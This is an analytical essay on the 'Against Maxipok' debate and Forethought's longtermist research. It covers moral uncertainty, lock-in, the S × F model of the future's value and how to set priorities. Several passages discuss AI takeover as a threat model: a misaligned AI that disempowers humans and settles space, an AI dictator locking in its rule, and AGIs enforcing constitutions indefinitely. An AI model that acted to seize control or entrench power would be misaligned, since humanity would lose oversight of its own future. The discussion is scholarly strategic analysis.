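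Threats could destroy value on a similar scale. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources, and Bob loses whether he gives in or refuses. MacAskill calculates the loss if people use 1% of all resources to carry out the worst possible threats. If the worst things are as bad as the best things are good, a future that otherwise uses everything well loses two percentage points, one for the good those resources could have done and one for the harm they did. If the worst things are a hundred times as bad, the future's total value is 0.99 − 1.00, slightly below zero. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and could then lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

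These harms matter for theories on which value has a low ceiling. On such theories, division alone wouldn't produce middling futures, because one group with a modest share could bring the whole civilisation close to the maximum. MacAskill and Assadi answer that other groups may create bad things, and that if badness has no limit, the result could be anywhere from fairly good to horrific. This is reasonable, but its force depends on how common such harms would be, and Forethought admits it has not looked deeply into threats.

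### Averaging over moral theories

Suppose someone gives equal credence to two theories that rate surviving futures from 0 to 1. Under the first, half the probability is below 0.1 and half is above 0.9. Under the second, all values are equally likely. Averaging the two puts 40% of the probability between 0.1 and 0.9, so the combined distribution is not dichotomous.

This affects what the person should do. Surviving futures are worth 0.5 on average on both theories, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 0.005. Another project might make surviving futures 0.1 better if the even theory is true and no better if the two-cluster theory is true. Its expected benefit is 0.05, ten times as much. It remains the better choice unless the person is more than 95% confident in the two-cluster theory.

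This argument assumes that the theories share a scale, and MacAskill and Assadi point out that they may not. If the best future is worth a thousand times as much on the two-cluster theory as on the even theory, all the futures that the even theory spreads between 0 and 1 lie at the bottom of a scale that runs to 1,000. The combined distribution then has two clusters again, and lowering the risk of extinction is worth about 2.5, fifty times as much as the other project.

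So the argument depends on how to compare amounts of value between moral theories, and philosophers have no agreed way of doing this. Within one theory, an improvement can be twice as large as another, but this doesn't give us a unit that also applies to rival theories. We can choose a unit by assuming that some quantity is the same size in each theory. This could be the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes, the gap between either of these and an outcome of zero value, how much value varies across all outcomes, or the badness of something familiar, like stubbing a toe.

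How we compare value across moral theories can decide which action is best. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare two options using three utilitarian theories. In the first theory value has no limits, in the second it has only an upper limit, and in the third it has both an upper and a lower limit. A cautious option offers a 90% chance of Common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious option offers a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If we treat the gap between extinction and the best future as equal in every theory, the cautious option is much better and the ambitious one is far worse than extinction. If we treat value as varying equally in every theory, the two options are almost equally good. If we match the theories in pairs, using judgements that both theories in a pair share, the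 ambitious option is much better.

Some theories that support Dichotomy put a low ceiling on value. None of the five methods that MacAskill and Assadi consider gives these theories higher stakes than theories without a ceiling. On two of the methods, the best future is worth the same with or without a ceiling. On the other three, it is worth less with a ceiling, provided the worst outcomes are worse than the best are good.

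People could fail to converge even if there were moral facts, as Forethought argued in its dilemma about the nature of morality. This counts against a defence of convergence that someone could offer, which claims that societies will fail to converge only if there are no moral facts, and that less is at stake if there are none. The second claim is also doubtful, since many people who deny that there are moral facts still think that suffering matters a great deal, including the suffering of those nobody cares about.

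Extremity of the Best is harder to dismiss. Suppose two theories agree that ordinary uses of resources are worth 1 unit, but the best uses are worth 10 units on one theory and 1,000 on the other. Someone who is 90% confident in the modest theory should expect the best uses to be worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109 units. More than nine-tenths of that value comes from the extreme theory.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that the same reasoning applies to figures above 1,000. On a more extreme theory, the best uses are worth 100,000. It would be odd to think this theory a hundred times less likely than the previous one. If it is only ten times less likely, it adds 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 to the expected value, compared with 100 from the previous theory. A theory with a figure of ten billion would add even more, and the total grows without limit, as in the St Petersburg game. They conclude that comparing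 theories in this way gives too much weight to extreme claims.

The reply shows that something has gone wrong but doesn't offer a better method. Making the theories agree about the best and worst outcomes would avoid the problem, but MacAskill and Moorhouse reject that approach. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under that approach, anyone who learned this should have given theories with unlimited value less than a billionth of their previous weight, even in choices whose effects had not changed. They find it more plausible to make the theories agree on how much value varies, but Extremity of the Best also has the higher stakes under that method. Uncertainty therefore does little to weaken that defence of Dichotomy, and the division of resources is the better argument against it.

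### Do only catastrophes last?

Someone could accept that middling futures are possible and still think that nobody today can predictably affect which one we get. MacAskill and Assadi use the term "persistence scepticism" for the view that the effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in values all eventually disappear, and only extinction is permanent.

If this were true, it would support maximising the chance that a civilisation originating with humans survives, which is a narrower aim than Maxipok's. An AI that killed everyone would probably go on to build its own civilisation, which would still have originated with humans. So the narrower rule gives no reason to work on aligning AI with human values, which the philosopher Toby Ord ranks in *The Precipice* as the highest priority. Sceptics could object that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours. But they would then be predicting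 how good a civilisation will be in the far future, and Forethought sees no strong reason why someone who can do that couldn't also compare a world dominated by the United States with one dominated by China.

Human extinction also might not leave our part of the universe empty. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that, if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would eventually build an advanced civilisation. If none did, it puts the chance that aliens would settle the region at about 50%. On those figures, the chance of the region staying empty is less than a quarter. If the replacements were as good as we are on average, preventing human extinction would be worth about 75% less than if nothing would replace us.

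### How lock-in could happen

Advanced technology could make lock-in possible, meaning that civilisation could enter a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Empires and creeds have come and gone, which seems to support scepticism about lock-in, but they changed partly because rulers died, couldn't choose the values of the next generation, and faced new inventions and foreign rivals. Advanced technology could remove all these causes.

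Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do the full range of human intellectual work, might enforce laws indefinitely. A dominant government could train an AGI to uphold a constitution, put it in charge of the army and police, and store copies in many places so that no accident could destroy them all. As the AGIs in use learned and changed, officials could restart the original and ask it whether they were still faithful to the constitution. Forethought compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means. Two rival countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, if each could verify what the other's AI systems were built to do. Rulers might also live forever or design citizens who support them, and believers could alter their own minds so that no evidence would weaken their faith.

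Space settlement could make a division of power permanent. An attacker would have to cross light years in plain view, with information about its targets that was years out of date. The defender could surround a star system with dust, which would cause nuclear explosions when it hit a ship travelling near the speed of light, or could threaten to destroy everything worth capturing. Whoever first claimed a system could then keep it or trade it on their own terms. MacAskill thinks defenders of star systems are more likely than not to have the advantage, but he isn't confident, and he notes that ideas could still spread between secure territories.

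Lock-in could also start before any of this technology exists. A government that is secure for 10 years could use them to secure another 20, and use those to secure another 40. But longer terms are not enough to make its rule permanent. If the risk of losing power stays at 10% per term, the government has a 35% chance of lasting ten terms, or about 10,000 years, but is certain to fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each term, it has about an 81% chance of never falling. MacAskill shows that, in general, a government can have a chance of lasting forever only if its risk per year shrinks faster than in inverse proportion to the time that has passed.

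MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. Both are judgements that depend heavily on AGI arriving soon and speeding up other technology. How much lock-in matters also depends on how much value it would remove. A lock-in that is as likely as extinction but removes 5% of the future's value does only a twentieth of the expected damage of extinction.

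An AGI that keeps learning might be less fixed than this account assumes. New evidence could change its plans, and new experiences could change what its concepts mean. A constitution that protects "persons" might have quite different effects once minds can merge or copy themselves. Consulting the original AGI would help only if it could make sense of cases its makers never imagined. The constitution's influence could still last even if interpretations of it drifted. Forethought counts an event as lock-in if it greatly narrows the range of likely outcomes, and adopting such a constitution could do that.

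Chance could end a lock-in too. Rational agents sometimes have reason to act at random, such as to keep an opponent guessing, and over a long enough time an AI dictator's random choices might end its rule. It could avoid randomizing choices that affected its survival, but even a tiny risk would almost certainly end the regime eventually if the risk never shrank. At one in a million per century, the regime would last 100 million years on average.

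Whether Maxipok gives the right answer can depend on how long a regime lasts. In the Strong World Government example, forming the government removes a 1% risk of extinction but permanently reduces the future's value by 5%. Suppose instead that the government lasts 100 million years out of a billion, that value builds up at a steady rate, and that society recovers fully afterwards. The loss is then only 0.5% of the future's value, so forming the government is the right choice, as Maxipok recommends. The loss outweighs the extra safety only if the government's authoritarian order lasts for more than a fifth of the future.

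## Can a weaker version of the view survive, and what follows for priorities?

How much value we could lose by following Maxipok depends on how much people could improve the futures in which humanity survives. MacAskill thinks improving those futures could add far more value than making survival certain. But if most of that gain would come from avoiding near-worthless outcomes, a weaker form of Dichotomy could still be right.

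### Surviving and Flourishing

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) models the expected value of the future as S × F. Surviving (S) is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe this century. Flourishing (F) is the average value of the future if we avoid it, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%, which is close to what MacAskill believes. The future is then worth 8% of the best feasible one. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

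The ratio is S(1 − F) / F(1 − S), and it depends heavily on the inputs. It is 1.9 if S is 65% and F is 50%, but 9,801 if S is 99% and F is 1%. Forethought guesses that it is around 100.

Forethought adds that a world that needs saving is probably badly run. Suppose our world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that our world is badly run, so the future they saved is worth, on average, only 1.9% as much as the best one. Preventing catastrophes is then worth about a fifth of what we would calculate from the averages.

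The correlation might also run the other way. If computers can produce much more intelligence per operation than we realise, AI takeover is more likely, but a civilisation that avoided it could create more value. Forethought thinks this argument is the weaker one but admits this is debatable.

A low F doesn't refute Dichotomy, because the same average value can come from futures that are all alike or from futures that differ greatly. Every surviving future might be worth 0.1, or one in ten might be worth 1 and the rest nothing. In the second case, the worthless futures are existential catastrophes on Bostrom's definition. The chance of avoiding existential catastrophe is then only 8%, and the whole 72-point gain comes from reducing existential risk, so under Maxipok we should pursue it.

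Forethought's definition of catastrophe is much narrower than Bostrom's. S counts only events this century that all but guarantee a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero. F leaves out futures that fall that low later, and the model assumes that nobody today can change how likely those are. So a two-cluster version of the example needs slightly different numbers, such as nine in ten surviving futures worth 1% and the rest worth 91%. The model counts a civilisation stuck forever at 1% of its potential as a survivor, even though it has surely suffered a drastic loss.

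AI takeover is hard to classify for the same reason. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill wrote that humans would survive in most scenarios where AI disempowers them, and that the AI would still settle space in nearly all such scenarios. He concluded that AI safety is about who guides the long-term future, since there will be one either way. Whether preventing a takeover counts as Surviving or Flourishing then depends on how much the AI's civilisation would be worth. Forethought sensibly refuses to strengthen its case by reclassifying work on preventing takeover.

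### Great futures as a narrow target

Whether futures form two clusters depends on how surviving societies would fall short. In *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a society that survives but tries no harder than we do to bring about the best outcomes. They call a moral view "fussy" if, on that view, such a society has very little chance, say below 1%, of reaching a mostly-great future, and "easygoing" if the chance is good. They conclude that most plausible views are fussy. If value grows in proportion to resources, a mostly-great future requires using most of the reachable universe in almost exactly the best way. Most views that put a ceiling on value are fussy too.

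Their examples are mistakes that contented people might never notice. A future society might own digital minds as we own software. If those minds matter morally, their treatment could waste most of the future's value, even if none of them suffers. If the society instead gave them full voting rights, they could soon outnumber human voters and control the government, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance. A society might also fill space with blissful minds that have no friendships or knowledge, or with rich and varied lives that use resources that could have supported far more bliss. Each of these futures is close to ideal on some theories of wellbeing and close to worthless on others.

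History makes such mistakes more plausible. Slavery and the subjugation of women often did not seem wrong even to their victims. Farms now keep tens of billions of animals in misery every year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think this suffering may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

They illustrate the problem with a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. One very low factor therefore makes the future's value low even if the others are high. With five factors, the average value is 0.5⁵, or about 0.031. The value is 0.034 at the 75th percentile and 0.48 at the 99.9th.

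The model produces a single peak near zero and a long, thin tail, so it doesn't support Dichotomy. If we treat the future at the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible one, about 81% of futures are worth less than a tenth of it, 18% are worth between a tenth and a half, and under 2% are worth more than half. The 18% in the middle contribute about 56% of the total expected value. Treating them all as failures, or all as successes, would ignore important differences in value.

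However, this result depends on letting each factor take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose each factor is instead either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The average is still 0.031, but one future in 32 is now perfect and the rest are worthless, so Dichotomy holds. Someone can therefore agree that many things have to go right and still believe that futures fall into two clusters. Whether futures cluster this way depends on whether a society can get factors such as the treatment of digital minds partly right.

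The factors may not be independent either, since a society that reflects carefully might do well on all of them. If all five always had the same value, 13% of futures would be worth more than 0.5, though the distribution of value would still have only one peak. When the factors are independent, fewer than one in a thousand futures are worth that much.

A more serious flaw is that the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. A civilisation could spread suffering wildlife across the galaxy, or treat digital minds cruelly on a vast scale. If one of the five factors can fall anywhere between −1 and 1, half of all futures are bad and the average value is zero. Raising another factor, such as the size of civilisation, then makes good futures better and bad futures worse, so we can't assume that more power or resources will improve the future. The S × F model has a similar weakness,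 because Forethought assumes that F is positive, and raising S is good only if that assumption holds.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that uncertainty makes great futures a narrower target. Even if we only suspect that the value produced per unit of resources is heavy-tailed, our overall forecast is heavy-tailed too. Suppose we are 90% confident that no use of resources is more than 100 times as good as a typical one, and 10% confident in a distribution where one use in 1,000 is at least 1,000 times as good. We should then expect one use in 10,000 to be that good. They call this part of the argument fairly robust.

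This seems to conflict with *Beyond Existential Risk*, which is agnostic about Extremity of the Best and warns about extreme hypotheses. The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate two kinds of uncertainty. Someone who is sure that pleasure is what matters, but unsure how much of it a computer could produce, can measure every possibility on one scale, and physical limits cap the amount. The 2025 argument works well for this kind of uncertainty. The 2026 warning applies when someone is unsure which moral theory is true, because they have no agreed common scale.

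### A weaker Dichotomy

In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) summarised their paper for the Effective Altruism Forum. The most detailed objections came from Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher whose method Forethought uses to compare the importance of problems. He argued that Maxipok is a heuristic, so calling it false is a category mistake. Since no heuristic is right every time, he said, we should judge Maxipok by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might follow.

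Cotton-Barratt was more willing to accept the paper than the forum post, because the paper openly replaces the rule of thumb with a precise claim about whether certain actions exist. But he found this claim much stronger than the original, and doubted that he would have accepted it even when he broadly believed in Maxipok. Before giving up a useful rule, he would want practical guidance for finding better actions, and some reason to expect that people who looked for them would do better than people who followed Maxipok. He accused MacAskill and Assadi of something like a motte-and-bailey, in which someone defends a modest claim and then acts as if they had established a bolder one.

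He is right about the missing comparison. Strong World Government shows that Maxipok can give bad advice, but one invented case doesn't show how often it does. But MacAskill and Assadi's claim is about the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, and a rule that worked in ordinary cases but failed in those could do more harm than good. To settle this, we would need to know how often safety and quality conflict in such decisions, and whether people who weigh them case by case make fewer mistakes than people who follow the rule.

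Cotton-Barratt also thought that the strong Dichotomy was implausible from the start and that Bostrom would probably not have accepted it. He suggested a weaker version about lock-ins that predictably affect the total value of the future and move us away from the best outcomes. He found it plausible that most of these lock-ins leave less than 10% of the value the future would otherwise have had. If so, most harmful lock-ins are already existential catastrophes. He allowed for exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't, but thought the claim could still guide many decisions.

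This version is much easier to defend. It allows for futures of intermediate value, provided that few of the lock-ins we can foresee lead to them. It also measures the loss against what would have happened otherwise. If a civilisation that stayed free would have achieved only a tenth of the best feasible value, a lock-in has to push the future below a hundredth of the best feasible value to count.

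We can test the claim roughly with the five-factor model. Suppose a lock-in fixes one factor, such as the treatment of digital minds, at a random level. The factor would otherwise have been 0.5, and the other four stay the same. The lock-in does harm if it fixes the factor below 0.5, but it leaves less than 10% of the value only if the factor is below 0.05. Only one harmful lock-in in ten would be an existential catastrophe.

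A lock-in that settles everything is far more destructive. If a free civilisation would have reached 0.9 on each of the five factors, the future would have been worth 0.59. If a dictator or a misaligned AI instead fixes all five at random, about 84% of the harmful lock-ins leave less than a tenth of that value. If a free civilisation would have reached only the model's average of 0.031, the share of harmful lock-ins that leave less than a tenth of its value falls to 43%, because there was less value to lose.

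The weaker Dichotomy is therefore most plausible for sweeping lock-ins in a world that would otherwise have gone well. It is doubtful for narrower lock-ins, such as a flawed rule for dividing up space or a bad law on the rights of digital minds. It is also hard to reconcile with the pessimism of *No Easy Eutopia*, since someone who expects free societies to waste most of their potential has less reason to think that lock-in would destroy nearly all of the future's value.

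Accepting the weaker view would still change what many followers of Maxipok do. If most bad lock-ins are existential catastrophes, preventing them reduces existential risk, so Maxipok already recommends much of the work that MacAskill and Assadi want. The two sides would then disagree mainly about lock-ins that would remove a tenth or a half of the future's value, where Maxipok gives no guidance.

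### Agreeing on what to avoid

Maxipok may also be easier for people to agree to support. Sharmake, another forum commenter, argued that people want such different futures that "making the future go well" requires moral assumptions many of them won't share. Rival governments might agree not to do things that could kill everyone, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent, or even on how to choose them. Someone who tries to settle such questions without broad agreement may end up trying to impose an answer.

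This is a good reason to give extinction special attention, but it is a weaker defence of Maxipok, because people disagree about which other outcomes are existential catastrophes. Some environmentalists would like to leave most of the universe as a permanent nature preserve, which a total utilitarian would regard as a near-total loss. Preventing AI takeover also requires a view about who should be in charge instead.

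MacAskill responds to moral disagreement by proposing "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. He suggests that in viatopia existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, many futures remain possible, and people make major decisions after careful reflection. People who want very different futures might all prefer this to letting a rival choose the future.

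But keeping options open is valuable only if people later choose well among them. Forethought doubts that reflection would lead most people to the same correct view, so viatopia may have to rely partly on bargaining between groups that still disagree. Some groups will also see delay as a loss. For example, a government that expects to win a race for resources has little reason to wait while others reflect.

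### Working on the quality of the future

MacAskill and Assadi propose replacing Maxipok with a principle that altruists should avoid harmful lock-ins and improve any that occur. They recommend working on "grand challenges", meaning events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. If S is 80% and F is 10%, that is equivalent to raising S by 0.08 percentage points or F by 0.01 points. A great many events could meet this threshold, so it is better for listing problems than for ranking them. It also measures the importance of the whole event, though one person or organisation might influence only a small part of it.

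Some of their suggestions would delay lock-in. Governments could agree to limit the computing power used to train AI, ban the settlement of space for a time, or write treaties that lapse unless the parties renew them. Treaties that lapse would reduce the risk that today's negotiators bind later people who understand the issues much better. A pause in AI development might achieve more if it came later, once AI systems can help with difficult moral and strategic questions. But an earlier pause would give people time to make the systems good at such questions, and might make later pauses easier to arrange.

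Other suggestions would improve the lock-ins that happen anyway. They include preventing any one country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AGI, encouraging moral reflection before irreversible decisions, and keeping ideologues and would-be dictators away from the design of permanent institutions. Some could conflict with safety. Spreading power among many groups makes a permanent tyranny less likely, but it may make it harder to stop one of them from building a bioweapon.

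MacAskill considers tractability, or how much a problem yields to extra effort, the strongest argument against his position, which is why he claims only that work on Flourishing is roughly as important as work on Surviving. Forethought guesses that the problem of poor futures is about 100 times as large as the problem of not surviving, and 10 to 100 times as neglected. By these figures, work on Flourishing would be 1,000 to 10,000 times as valuable if both problems were equally tractable. Forethought evidently does not take that figure literally, since it concludes only that the two are comparable.

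This caution is reasonable because most people already want to survive. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million, which implies that Americans together would pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Advocates of safety can draw on that desire as people come to understand the risks. But few people care how distant galaxies are used, and some may oppose reforms such as welfare rights for AIs. A single foundation can also stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, while rules on AI rights or space usually need governments, often several, to agree.

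Timing is a further difficulty. Some of these problems will arise only after AI has become far more capable, when AI systems could do much of the work and today's efforts may be irrelevant. Others may arrive too soon. AI safety and AI governance took many years to develop, so new fields might not produce results before superintelligence exists. Forethought thinks its proposals look better if AGI is at least three years away.

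Forethought's main reason for optimism is that tractability usually varies less than scale or neglectedness. Suppose that doubling the effort on a typical problem solves 10% of it. On a problem ten times less tractable, each doubling solves only 1%, so solving 10% takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the effort. Forethought thinks problems this hard usually have some special feature, such as being impossible in principle or having no clear way to approach them. This is a reasonable argument about slow progress, but it assumes that effort helps rather than harms. Someone campaigning for a space treaty might help to make a bad division of space permanent.

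With S at 80% and F at 10%, one percentage point of F is worth as much as eight points of S. A campaign for AI rights would then do more good than a stockpile of protective equipment if it raised F by more than an eighth as much as the stockpile raised S. Epidemiologists can estimate how many infections the equipment would prevent, but nobody has a comparable way to estimate how a law passed this decade would change the average value of the long-term future.
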